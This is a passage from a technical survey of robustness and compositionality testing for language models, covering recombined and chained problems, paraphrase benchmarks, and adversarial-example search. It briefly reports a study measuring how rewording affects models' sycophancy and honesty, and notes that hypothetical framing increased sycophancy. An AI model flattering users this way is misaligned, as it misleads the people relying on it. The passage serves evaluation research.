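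3. **Concatenating examples.** The program writes two questions one after the other, with a separator between them. The correct output is both logical forms in the same order.

The question about the highest mountain is ungrammatical, but its logical form is correct. The bad grammar may be tolerable in training data, but it would be a flaw in a test because a model could fail simply by misreading the sentence.

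Data recombination changes the input and output together, whereas ordinary data augmentation keeps the output fixed. The relation is therefore answer-changing. It relies on the assumption that a phrase's meaning doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence. Jia and Liang note that anaphora, such as a pronoun referring back to something earlier, breaks this assumption, but they say the assumption holds in most semantic parsing datasets.

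They trained a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model, on equal numbers of original and recombined examples. The table shows its accuracy on GeoQuery, flight queries (ATIS), and questions from eight subject areas (Overnight).

| | GeoQuery | ATIS | Overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recombination | 85.0% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Entities only | 85.4% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Whole phrases only | 87.5% | not used | 75.9% |
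| Pairs of examples joined | 84.6% | 79.0% | 75.7% |
| Best combination of operations | 89.3% | 83.3% | 77.5% |

The operations worked best together. The 4.3-point gain on GeoQuery amounts to only 12 more correct answers out of 280 test questions, and it comes from the best of five settings. The gain on ATIS is stronger evidence.

Part of the benefit may come from the length of the added examples. In an experiment with artificial data, Jia and Liang found that adding longer training examples helped more than adding short ones, even though they tested the network only on short examples.

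In 2020 Jacob Andreas proposed a looser rule that needs no grammar. If two fragments occur in the same context somewhere in the data, either may replace the other elsewhere. For example, "The clinic ordered 40 doses" and "The clinic returned 40 doses" share a context, so the rule can turn "The hospital ordered gloves" into "The hospital returned gloves". The rule is easy to apply to many kinds of data, but sharing one context doesn't make two fragments interchangeable everywhere. The same swap would turn "The nurse ordered lunch and it arrived at noon" into "The nurse returned lunch and it arrived at noon", which makes little sense.

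### New combinations of known parts

Recombined examples can serve as a test if the tester leaves some combinations out of the training data. For example, a model might learn "jump", "walk" and "walk twice", and then have to carry out "jump twice". Since the model saw both words in training, an unfamiliar word can't explain a failure.

*CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) summarizes three well-known tests of this kind. In SCAN, a model must turn simple commands into actions. Recurrent networks succeeded only when the test commands were very similar to those in training. CFQ uses complex database queries, and newer transformer models did well on familiar structures but much worse on new ones. In COGS, a model must give the meaning of a sentence. Models often failed when a familiar verb appeared in a different construction, such as "gave the patient a dose" after "gave a dose to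 the patient".

These results are easy to interpret when researchers control all of a model's training data. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, argue that researchers lose this control with pretrained models, because the held-out combination may have appeared in the training text, which is hard to check. They call this problem "combination leakage". It mainly undermines successes, since failing on a combination still counts as a failure even if the combination was in the training text.

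An alternative is to show a model every example and ask it for the rule. The input is four letters, each with two possible values, so there are 16 inputs. The output is a grid of 16 cells, and each letter controls four of them. The model writes a Python program that should reproduce all 16 examples.

The score depends on how much the program has to list. A program that has worked out what each letter does needs eight entries, each linking one letter to four cells, for a size of 8 × 5 = 40. One that simply copies out the examples needs 16 × 20 = 320. Each wrong output adds 20 to the size, and the score is

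C = 100 × (320 − size) / (320 − 40)

with sizes outside the range from 40 to 320 moved to the nearer end.

When each letter controlled one row of the grid, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.8. When each letter controlled four random cells, none of the 11 models averaged more than 10. In the random-cell task, o3-mini's programs were almost always correct but mostly just listed the examples, while GPT-4o wrote short programs that got nearly all 16 examples wrong.

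This test avoids the question of what a model has already seen, but it measures something slightly different. The rule for random cells is as short as the rule for rows but much harder to spot, so a low score may reflect poor pattern-finding. A model might also combine parts correctly in ordinary language without being able to write down how. Invented words, like those in the reasoning test by Sadhu and colleagues, are another way to make a combination new.

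### Mixed texts with mixed labels

In *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification*, Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues (2022) also consider inputs whose correct label is a mixture rather than a single answer. They call a change "sibylvariant" if it alters the correct label in a known way. One example is changing "I love pizza" to "I hate pizza" in a test of sentiment. Another is joining a text about surfing to one about machine learning, which makes the correct label a mixture of the two topics.

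They blend texts with three operations. TextMix puts one text after the other, SentMix also shuffles the sentences, and WordMix shuffles all the words. If the two texts have n₁ and n₂ tokens, the label gives the first topic the weight

λ = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

and the second topic the rest. With 60 tokens on surfing and 40 on machine learning, the correct label is 60% surfing and 40% machine learning. A classifier earns credit for each topic in proportion to its weight.

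Harel-Canada and colleagues tested BERT classifiers on six datasets. On five of them, changes that altered the label, including mixtures of texts, exposed more errors than changes that preserved it. But the classifiers had been trained only on texts with a single label, so some of the errors may have occurred just because the task was new to them. The researchers concede that mixtures may seem unnatural, but argue that people can recognize a mixed text and adjust.

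This argument is plausible for topics but weaker for sentiment. A long, neutral plot summary followed by "I hated it" is a negative review, although most of its words express no opinion. If the tester joins it to a short rave, the reviews' token counts are a poor measure of how positive the result is. The movie reviews also average 234 tokens and the classifiers read at most 250, so when two were joined, much of the second could have been cut off while still counting toward the label.

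### Chained arithmetic and the independence baseline

A joined problem gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so some drop in accuracy is inevitable. The fair comparison is with the success rate expected if the model solved each component independently. For k components with success rates p₁ to pₖ, this is

P(all correct) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

A model that solves 90% of single problems should therefore solve both problems in 81% of pairs, and all eight in 43% of groups of eight. Only a result below this baseline suggests that combining the problems adds difficulty.

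*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) applied this baseline to 1,200 pairs of GSM8K problems. In one pair, the first problem is to find the number of female unicorns in Scotland, which is 6. The second is to find the size of Timothy's locker. Peter's locker is X cubic inches, where X is the answer to the first problem. It is a quarter the size of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's, so Timothy's is 8 × 6 = 48 cubic inches.

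To get the new answers, the researchers changed a number in a program that solved the second problem and ran it again. They had two models try each altered problem 16 times. If fewer than four attempts matched the program's answer, the researchers checked the problem by hand. They rewrote about a quarter of the problems to make them sensible.

If a model's accuracy is S₁ on the first problems and S₂ on the altered second ones, the gap is

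Δ = S_comp − S₁ × S₂

where S_comp is its accuracy on the pairs. Multiplying averages like this is accurate if the pairing is random. If hard problems tend to be paired with other hard problems, the expected rate is higher than S₁ × S₂, and if they tend to be paired with easy ones it is lower. Multiplying the two success rates within each pair before averaging would avoid this error.

Most models fell below the baseline. In four model families, the cheaper model's shortfall was 2 to 12 times as large as the more expensive one's, though the two often scored similarly on single problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved over 80% of the competition problems in MATH but less than 60% of these pairs of school problems.

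Hosseini and colleagues then looked for the cause and found that several models got the first problem wrong more often when a second one followed it, typically by overlooking a word such as "each" or a phrase such as "per month". Some also failed the second problem more often than usual after solving the first correctly. Memorized answers were an unlikely cause, because most models did about as well on the altered second problems as on the originals.

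The study also put two unrelated problems in one prompt. The first problem barely lowered performance on the second, which suggests that most of the difficulty in chained problems came from having to use the earlier answer. A tester who only wants to know whether a model can handle several questions at once should therefore use independent questions and report the result separately from chained problems. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and most leading models of late 2026 could probably solve a chain of two school problems.

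### Several tasks on one web page

*Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop. Its benchmark, CompWoB+, combines simple web tasks, such as clicking a button, logging in or reading a value from a table. A program picks three to eight tasks from a set of ten and puts them on one page. For each number of tasks, there are 100 pages, made up of ten random versions of each of ten combinations.

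Li and colleagues give no independence baseline, but the results for three tasks are enough for an estimate. GPT-4o mini completed 97% of those pages, so its success rate per task was about 0.97^(1/3), or 99%. For eight tasks, independence then predicts

0.97^(8/3) ≈ 92%

| | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three tasks | 97% | 85% |
| Eight tasks, expected if independent | 92% | 65% |
| Eight tasks, observed | 46% | 19% |
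| Eight tasks, after practice on separate parts | 88% | 61% |

Both models fell far below the baseline. GPT-4o mini's score of 46% is equivalent to completing each task about 91% of the time, down from 99%. For Qwen3-8B, the equivalent rate fell from 95% to 81%.

The baseline is uncertain. With 100 pages, the true rates for three tasks could plausibly be as low as 92% and 77%, which would lower the expected rates for eight tasks to about 80% and 50%. The ten tasks may also differ in difficulty. If one hard task caused all of Qwen3-8B's failures and never appeared twice on a page, the model would have to fail it half the time to score 85% with three tasks, and its expected score with eight would be 60% instead of 65%. Both corrections are far too small to explain the results, but measuring each task alone would give a better baseline.

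It is less clear that the gap comes from a difficulty with combining tasks. A page with eight tasks also has more code to read, a longer instruction and more actions to plan. The models might do just as badly on a page with three tasks and a lot of irrelevant material. A tester could check this by adding inactive elements to a three-task page until it is as long as an eight-task page.

Combining tasks can also create ambiguities that the individual tasks don't have. In one example from the paper, the instruction is to copy a value into a text field and press "Submit", then click "Download", then select an option and click "Submit". The page has two "Submit" buttons, and the model has to work out which one belongs to each task.

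Li and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model divides the page into parts, tries each part separately, and then uses its successful attempts as examples when it handles the whole page. This raised the scores on eight tasks to 88% and 61%, close to the independence baseline, which confirms that the models could do most of the individual tasks. But the method also shortens the input at each step, checks each attempt with a program, and lets the model try again after a failure, so it is unclear which of these changes contributed most to the improvement.

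### When a model can solve the parts

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides 354 mathematics problems into intermediate steps. It tests language models on each step alone, then on the whole problem with no help, with a list of the steps, and with the steps and their answers. It splits problems instead of joining them, but makes the same comparison between parts and whole.

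For each of six models, between 33% and 48% of the problems fell into what the paper calls the composition gap, meaning that the model solved every tested step alone but never solved the whole problem, even when given the answers to the steps. After the researchers removed likely grading errors, the range was 24% to 37%.

These figures come only from problems that an earlier model, Qwen3-8B-Base, failed in all eight attempts despite solving each tested step at least once, so they don't apply to mathematics problems in general. A step counted as solved if the model got it right in just one of eight attempts. A model with a 20% chance of success on each step would meet this requirement 83% of the time, but it would get two such steps right in a single attempt only 4% of the time.

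Giving the model the answers to the steps removes that problem, but the model might still fail because the last step is hard in itself. The researchers didn't test that step separately because it combines the earlier results into the final answer, so testing it alone would have given the answer away. In one case, Qwen3-8B solved both tested steps in all eight attempts, but failed the whole problem all eight times after receiving both answers. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, solved it in six of eight attempts with the same help. The problem was therefore solvable, but we can't tell whether Qwen3-8B lacked a general ability to combine results or just couldn't do that last step.

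CompoST tests whether a model trained on simple questions can interpret more complex ones whose parts all appeared in training. The model translates questions about facts in DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia, into a query language. It might learn from "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" and "Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?", and then have to translate "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson and parent of ..."

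Schmidt and colleagues made three versions of the dataset, in which the training questions use at most 75%, 50% or 25% of the links between facts in the full question. The best model, GPT-4o mini fine-tuned on the task, had F1 scores of 0.45, 0.26 and 0.09 on the three test sets. (F1 measures how well the query's results match the correct ones, from 0 to 1.) When the prompt contained solved examples that covered all the parts, the best scores were 0.57, 0.55 and 0.51.

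The hardest version improved the most, from 0.09 to 0.51. Much of the original failure may therefore have come from not recalling the parts. But the setup with examples also used larger questions for training or for choosing the prompt, so the examples may not account for all of the improvement.

The paper's second score compares a model's answer to each question with its answers to the smaller questions that make it up. A correct answer counts fully only if the model also answers all the smaller questions correctly. A wrong answer counts against the model only if it correctly answers enough of the smaller questions to cover the whole question. This is a good way to avoid penalizing a model for failing to combine parts it could not answer. But the score doesn't adjust for the independence baseline, so a model that makes occasional random errors will also lose points on large questions.

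Questions become harder to follow as they get longer. In the combined question, "and parent of Malia Obama" could describe the spouse or the child. Both readings happen to lead to Barack Obama, but with more conditions, different readings will often have different answers, and only one counts as correct in the scoring.

### Skills learned separately

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled at least the final stage of training. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct two mathematical skills at a time, then tested it on problems that required both. The reinforcement learning stage included no such problems.

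Performance on the separate skills often improved a lot. For example, accuracy on counting shapes in rotated polygons rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. Performance on the combined problems usually improved little or not at all. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing either skill in a pairing with a similar one substantially reduced the gain.

Sun and colleagues chose combinations that a model can't solve by simply applying one skill after the other. This makes the test more interesting, but it means that there is no simple independence baseline. Some combined problems also seem to need knowledge that neither skill provides. One pairing teaches the model to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the real roots of a polynomial. The combined problem asks for the greatest common divisor of these two polynomials:

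x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so a model that found the real roots of both polynomials and looked for common ones would find none. Training on this pairing produced no improvement, which is less surprising because the two skills help so little with the example.

### Training on joined problems

Recombination began as a way to produce training data, and Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) use it that way again in *Composition-RL*. In the kind of reinforcement learning they use, a model attempts each problem several times and learns from the difference between good and bad attempts, so it learns nothing from a problem if every attempt is correct. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on MATH, it eventually solved about 75% of the problems on every attempt. Joining easy problems makes them hard enough for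 the model to learn from again.

Their method would join the clinic and school questions like this:

1. It names the first answer: "Let X be the number of doses the clinic has left." X is 28.
2. It replaces a number in the second question with a variable: "A school ordered 90 masks on Tuesday and had used Y of them by Thursday."
3. It adds a sentence that makes Y equal to the original number: "Y is 7 more than X."

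Since Y is still 35, the answer is still 55. The relation is simply

f(T(x₁, x₂)) = f(x₂)

so nobody has to calculate a new answer. The disadvantage for testing is that a model could recall the second answer without solving the first question. In the attempts that Xu and colleagues analyzed, only 0.43% reached the right final answer with the wrong value for X, so this rarely happened. Still, Hosseini and colleagues' approach is safer for a test because it changes the final answer.

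Joining problems this way made them harder. Before joining, one small model solved 81.5% of a set of MATH problems in all eight attempts, and another solved 88.5%. If the joined problems were random pairs from that set, and success on one problem in a pair were independent of success on the other, the expected rates would be about 66% and 78%. The actual rates were 41.4% and 60.0%.

Training on joined problems also improved performance on ordinary ones. Averaged over six mathematics and science benchmarks, the gains over ordinary training with the same number of updates were 3.3, 3.7 and 4.3 points for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and 10.5 points for one with 30 billion. The last figure may overstate the benefit, because the 30-billion-parameter model's comparison run may have gone badly. With ordinary training it scored 29.2%, well below the 14-billion-parameter model's 37.5%.

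The improvement seems to depend on the link between the problems. With training sets of 12,000 problems, the smallest model averaged 28.1% after ordinary training and 30.3% after training on linked pairs. Putting two problems in one prompt without linking them lowered its average to 24.8%. Giving the model the value of X produced 28.0%, no better than ordinary training.

Models trained on pairs also improved on chains of three problems, from 40% to 69% for the smallest model and from 58% to 78% for the largest. This looks more encouraging than the OMEGA results, but Xu and colleagues gave the models direct practice at carrying a result from one problem to the next, while Sun and colleagues trained only on separate skills. Xu and colleagues also linked their training and test problems in the same way, so some of the gain on chains of three may come from familiarity with sentences like "Y is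 7 more than X", though this can't explain the smaller gains on ordinary benchmarks.

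## How the three families compare with paraphrase

### What counts as a paraphrase

Strictly, a paraphrase states the same thing in different words. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) note that linguists also accept approximate equivalence, which allows far more examples. Bhagat and Hovy call these looser pairs quasi-paraphrases and list 25 kinds of change that produce them. Some of these changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym or making a sentence passive, can preserve the truth conditions, but others, such as using a more general term, changing the tense or rounding a number, often alter them. "About 40 doses" is a reasonable quasi-paraphrase of "42 doses" in a news summary, but in an arithmetic problem the substitution would change the answer.

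Vila, Martí and Rodríguez (2014), in *Is This a Paraphrase? What Kind?*, also count texts with approximately the same meaning as paraphrases. They sort paraphrases by the linguistic change involved, such as a change of vocabulary, sentence structure or word order. Their typology includes added and deleted words, so some edits that count as expansion or abstraction here also count as paraphrase.

| Change to the clinic question | Is it a paraphrase? |
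|---|---|
| Syntactic rewriting | Yes, but a restricted kind that keeps the content words |
| Wordier restatement, or compression without loss | Yes |
| Adding or removing a fact | Not in the strict sense, though looser definitions allow small additions and deletions |
| Replacing numbers with variables | No |
| Data recombination | No, because the new input asks something that neither seed asks |

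Two questions can have the same answer without being paraphrases. For example, the question with six examination rooms has the same answer as the original but states an extra fact.

### How testers produce paraphrases

Back-translation rewords a sentence by translating it into another language and back. The translation system determines the new wording, so the tester has little control over what changes, and a good system may return almost the same sentence. Translation can also lose a distinction that the other language doesn't make. Finnish uses one pronoun, "hän", for both "he" and "she", so "she" may come back as "he". This is harmless in most arithmetic problems but can change the answer to a question about whom a pronoun refers to.

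Trained paraphrase models learn from pairs of sentences with similar meanings. Many of those pairs come from machine translation, including the 50 million that Iyyer and colleagues used, so the models can pick up translation errors.

Most testers now prompt a general-purpose model to paraphrase the text, and the prompt determines how much the result can differ in meaning from the original. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a prompt that asks for ten paraphrases of "Push the plate to the front of the stove" and also invites the model to add steps, conditions or checks. One result tells the robot to "move the plate forward without tipping". A robot that tipped the plate would satisfy the original instruction but not this one, so the result is an expansion.

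### Realism against diagnosis

Here is a free paraphrase of the clinic question:

"On Monday a health center bought 40 vaccine shots, and a dozen were gone by the end of the week. How many does it still have?"

A real user might well write this paraphrase, which is the main reason to test with free paraphrases. But it changes the vocabulary, the sentence structure and the form of a number at once. If a model gets it wrong, the tester can't tell whether "a dozen", "gone" or the new structure caused the error. Syntactic rewriting is somewhat less realistic but leaves fewer possible causes.

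A compromise is to sort paraphrases by what they change. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. It varies the wording of the action and the name of the object, separately and together, which gives 43 types of paraphrase and 4,092 instructions. Most of the types come from an extended version of Vila and colleagues' typology. Every task starts from the same simulated scene, so only the instruction distinguishes one task from another.

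Success rates for seven model configurations fell by 23 to 52 percentage points on paraphrased instructions. Free paraphrases alone would have shown only this overall drop. The sorted results show that object names matter most. Success was 20 to 51 points lower when the instruction renamed the object, for example from "stove" to "range", than when it kept the original name.

Indirect wording of the action also lowered success, from 83% with the original wording to about 48% for questions and hints. This drop is less clearly a failure, because a hint such as "The stove is still off" is only a very loose paraphrase of "Turn on the stove". The listener has to guess what the speaker wants to take it as an instruction.

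Other systems show a similar pattern. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) tests four small language models on science tasks in a text-based simulation. Their average score was 50.9 with the original instructions, between 50.4 and 52.2 with reworded actions, and 29.9 with synonyms for the objects. The contrast was weaker for a newer robot policy, *CoBoVLA* (2026). On LIBERO-Para, it succeeded 78% of the time when a contextual synonym replaced an object's name, such as "vessel" for "bowl", 77% when the instruction was a question, and 82% when it was a hint. Combining such a synonym with a reworded action lowered success to between 69% and 73%.

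### "Stove" and "hot plate"

Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, looked for the smallest edits with the largest effects. In simulation, the robot model π0.5 succeeded in 100% of 50 attempts when told to "switch on the stove" and in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered the same model's success rate on another task by 56 percentage points.

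One possible reason for the "hot plate" result is that the model was looking for a plate, a common object in these simulated kitchens. Watts and Cui don't test this explanation, and it wouldn't account for the failures with "range" that Kim and colleagues observed.

These extremes come from a search in which a language model proposed pairs of phrasings using earlier results, and the researchers kept the pairs with large, statistically significant differences. They tested 426 pairs for π0.5 without correcting for the number of comparisons, and estimate that about 21 would be significant by chance. Chance can't explain a difference between 100% and 2%, but it could explain some of the smaller differences.

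Ordinary rewordings did much less harm. On ten tasks from its training, π0.5 succeeded 93.6% of the time with natural rephrasings written by a language model. Only about 9 of the 200 test phrases for trained and untrained tasks used "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner", and replacing these words with "stove" raised success on those phrases by 45 points. The search shows how badly a single word can affect the model, while the natural rephrasings give a better idea of how often this would happen to a user.

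Wording had almost no effect on tasks outside the model's training. Success was 52% with the original instructions, 50% with natural rephrasings and 48% with deliberately convoluted ones. Watts and Cui suspect that the instruction has little influence on the model's actions in these tasks, in which case the model would pass any invariance test without being robust to rewording. They cite an earlier benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, on which even nonsensical instructions left success rates intact because the robot repeated memorized movements.

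Sensitivity to synonyms also varies between robot models. In *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (2026), a policy performed nearly as well on unfamiliar English phrasings as on those from its training. Replacing nouns in seven of ten commands, such as "stove" with "hob", lowered the score of one trained copy of the policy by 9.4 points.

### 34 models on six paraphrased benchmarks

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest tests of free paraphrase. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC-Challenge. The answer options and their order stayed the same. The researchers then tested 34 models, including GPT-4o mini.

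On average, a model changed its answer across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of the questions. Accuracy averaged about 59% on the original questions and 54% on the paraphrases, although the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

To see how often models did worse, Lunardi and colleagues made 1,000 versions of each benchmark by choosing a wording at random for every question. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original than on the middle half of these versions. This sounds dramatic, but a very small drop is enough. Suppose that wording matters for a quarter of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions, and that a model gets each of these right with half of the wordings. The standard deviation of its score across versions is then

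√(0.25 × 0.25 / 14,000) ≈ 0.2 points

The middle half of the scores lies within about 0.14 points of the center, so the count shows that drops are common, but not that they are large.

Some of the drop may come from faulty paraphrases, which the researchers did not check by hand. They give two unconvincing arguments that the paraphrases are sound. The first is that models did equally well on the first and fifth paraphrase of each set, but this would also happen if all five had the same rate of errors. The second is that adding more paraphrases produced more distinct answers, but the number of distinct answers can't fall as the tester adds wordings. The prompt also told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragments. This is risky for HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks which of four continuations best follows a passage, because the added ending may fit none of them.

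Consistency was a poor guide to quality among models with up to 15 billion parameters. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.51, compared with 0.79 for larger models. Four of the weakest models had identical accuracies on all six benchmarks, to the nearest percentage point, and all were close to the 25% expected from guessing. This would happen if each model always chose the same option, which would also make it perfectly consistent.

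### Why some rankings change and others don't

Although scores fell, the order of the 34 models barely changed. Kendall's tau between the original and paraphrased rankings was above 0.9 on every benchmark. Kostić and colleagues also found fairly stable rankings with synonyms and syntactic changes.

The robot models in LIBERO-Para changed rank much more. Based on the published success rates, 7 of the 21 pairs of models switched order, for a tau of only 0.33. VLA-Adapter fell from second place to sixth. But six of the seven models scored between 96% and 99% on the original instructions, so their original order meant very little. The 34 language models had average accuracies from 24% to 87%, so a drop of a few points can't reverse the order of most pairs.

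Some of the instability in other studies comes from counting rank swaps between nearly tied models, as in Brittlebench, or from probability-based scoring, as Hua and colleagues found.

### Rewording and presentation in agents

In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) compared two groups of changes to the questions given to agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps, sometimes using tools. The first group included paraphrases and synonym substitutions, and the second included reordered clauses, formatting changes and added distractors. The questions came from GSM8K and MATH, and from HotpotQA, which requires facts from several documents.

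For each change, the researchers measured how often the agent's final answer differed from its answer to the original question. They then calculated

gap = average rate for rewording − average rate for presentation changes

The gap averaged 19.7 points over 68 combinations of model, benchmark and agent design, and was positive in 64 of them. The two groups were matched by the number of characters each edit changed. Random variation between runs should raise both rates by similar amounts, so it can't easily explain the gap.

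Faulty variants might explain part of the difference. Qwen2.5-3B, a model with only 3 billion parameters, wrote the paraphrases and synonym substitutions, and a 7-billion-parameter model checked them. Simple programs made the other changes. Any variants that accidentally changed the question were therefore probably mostly in the first group, and an agent would be right to answer them differently.

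The size of the gap also depended on the model. It averaged 11.1 points over the 48 combinations without a Qwen model, which implies about 40 points over the 20 with one. Yet when Zhang and Guo tested a new model, Qwen2.5-14B, with 200 questions per combination instead of 20 to 50, the gap averaged only 1.1 points in the four combinations where they had predicted a positive gap. They count this result as support because three of the four gaps were positive, but four coin tosses produce at least three heads 31% of the time.

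When a second judge model rechecked 1,486 of the original decisions, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 combinations. Rewording probably affects some small models more than reordering or formatting does, but the 19.7-point figure is a poor estimate of the effect on other models.

### Rewording tests of honesty and sycophancy

Paraphrase can also check how robust tests of a model's behavior are. In July 2026, a small team did this in a five-day project, testing 14 models for honesty, willingness to attempt persuasion, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The team used GPT-4o mini to make 26 variations of each prompt, from typos and formatting changes to shifts in tone and framing.

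The team expected more capable models to be less affected, and changes in tone or framing to matter more than changes in formatting. They found no clear trend in either direction. In the sycophancy test, nearly all models changed more after a rewording than on a rerun of the same prompt, but the direction of the change varied. The most consistent effect came from presenting a request as hypothetical, which is arguably a different request rather than a rewording. This increased sycophancy, especially in weaker models, though a few older Llama models largely accounted for the gap between weaker and stronger models.

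The experiment used only two base prompts each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy, and ran each variation four times. With so few prompts, an effect may be specific to one scenario, and a real trend could easily go unnoticed. The results give some reason to test several wordings before reporting a sycophancy score, but they can't show how large the typical effect is.

### Small edits that change the meaning

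Paraphrase tests can detect when a model changes its answer but shouldn't, but not when it keeps its answer but should change it. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested for the second mistake in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They altered the meaning of 30 moral scenarios by changing a few words, or even one letter. For example, someone who cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" now does it "to shave him".

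After exclusions, 374 people rated either the original or the altered scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both sets. The instructions told both people and models that strange words were not errors.

| | Average change in rating |
|---|---|
| People | 2.20 |
| Centaur | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 |

(Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B with extra training on people's answers in psychology experiments.)

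GPT-4o mini rated a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners 3.86 and a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones 3.81, while people's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35. Replacing an elderly neighbor with an elderly mosquito in a scenario where someone closes an elevator door on them raised people's rating from −2.36 to 1.22, but GPT-4o mini's only from −3.47 to −3.28. An invariance test, which rewards a model for keeping its output the same, would have ranked GPT-4o mini as the most robust of the four models.

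Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models can't reliably stand in for human participants. That seems right for these four models, but all of them are old, and GPT-4o mini was small even for its time. Moral ratings also have no established correct answers. Human averages are a reasonable standard for the scenarios about the prisoners and the mosquito, but less so for some of the odder ones, such as one about helping a neighbor paint his dog.

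### GSM-SEM

Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GSM-SEM* that most robustness tests in mathematics are too shallow. Paraphrases, new names, new numbers and distractors largely leave a problem's facts and relationships in place, so they mainly test whether a model is invariant to surface form. Models can also memorize a fixed set of variants once researchers publish it.

GSM-SEM instead writes a new story around the same calculation. A problem about a plague infecting people might become one about a rumor spreading. The numbers and the answer stay the same, so testers can generate new variants without calculating new answers. The method works as follows:

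1. One prompt gives a language model the original question and its answer, and asks for a new question with the same calculation. Another prompt asks it to keep every number but change the scenario.
2. A program checks that the numbers match, and a judge model checks the quality.
3. Another program removes variants whose wording is too close to the original or to each other.
4. Three models try to solve each variant. If all three succeed, the variant stays only if its similarity to the original falls within a chosen range.

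For the released datasets, two people then reviewed every variant and rejected fewer than 3%.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for 4 of the 14 model settings. GSM-Plus is a collection of GSM8K variants that includes rephrasings, distractors and changed calculations. For the first "New story" column, GSM-SEM rewrote the original GSM8K problems, and for any later one it rewrote the problems in the column before it.

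| | Paraphrase | New story | GSM-Symbolic | New story | GSM-Plus | New story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | −0.1 | −2.6 | −1.3 | −7.6 | −3.8 | −9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.8 | −3.5 | −0.9 | −6.7 | −4.2 | −11.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.0 | −3.9 | −3.3 | −8.0 | −4.5 | −11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −1.1 | −6.8 | −3.4 | −9.7 | −5.8 | −13.1 |

Across all 14 settings, paraphrasing GSM8K lowered accuracy by an average of 1.2 points and new stories lowered it by 4.0. This supports the claim that a paraphrase test can miss weaknesses that a larger change would reveal.

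However, the fourth step selects for difficulty. It discards many of the variants that three models can all solve, so other models will probably find the remaining ones harder too. The strictest setting keeps only variants that at least one of the three models failed, and it produced the paper's largest average decline, a relative drop of about 28%. The comparison with paraphrase would be fair only if the paraphrases had gone through the same filter.

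Like syntactic rewrites and distractors, GSM-SEM keeps the original numbers, so it may not expose a memorized answer. Singh and colleagues partly address this by applying GSM-SEM to GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers first. For GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B, the combined drop was close to the sum of the drops from each change alone, so new numbers and new stories seem to cause mostly separate errors in these models. For GPT-5, the combined drop was about twice the sum.

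## How the three families compare with adversarial-example generation

The search that turned up "hot plate" belongs to an older practice called adversarial-example generation, in which a program looks for an input that makes a particular model fail. Let A(x) be the set of edits that the tester allows on the seed x, y the correct answer, and L a loss, which is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y. The ideal search finds the edit

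T* = argmax L(f(T(x)), y), over all T in A(x)

Trying every allowed edit usually takes too long, so most programs stop at the first one that makes the model's answer wrong. If an edit should change the answer, the program checks the model's answer against the new correct answer, g(y), instead of the original, y.

A family specifies what the tester edits, while "adversarial" describes how the tester chooses the edit. Testers can therefore use any of the three families in either way:

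| Family | Sampling | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic rewriting | Put every seed in the passive | Try ten structures per seed and keep one that the model gets wrong |
| Expansion | Add one random distractor | Try several distractors and keep the most damaging |
| Abstraction | Fill a template with random values | Look for values that make the model fail |
| Data recombination | Join random pairs of questions | Look for pairs that the model solves separately but not together |

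Iyyer and colleagues searched for adversarial examples by rewriting each sentence with their controlled paraphrase network, using ten randomly chosen templates. They counted an item as broken if the model got the original right and at least one paraphrase wrong. The network broke many more items than back-translation did, but raters had judged 18.3% of the network's outputs not to be paraphrases. At that rate, if the faults were independent, about 87% of items would have at least one faulty paraphrase among the ten (1 − 0.817¹⁰). A tester therefore has to check the paraphrases that a model got wrong before counting them as model errors.

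### Distractor sentences for SQuAD

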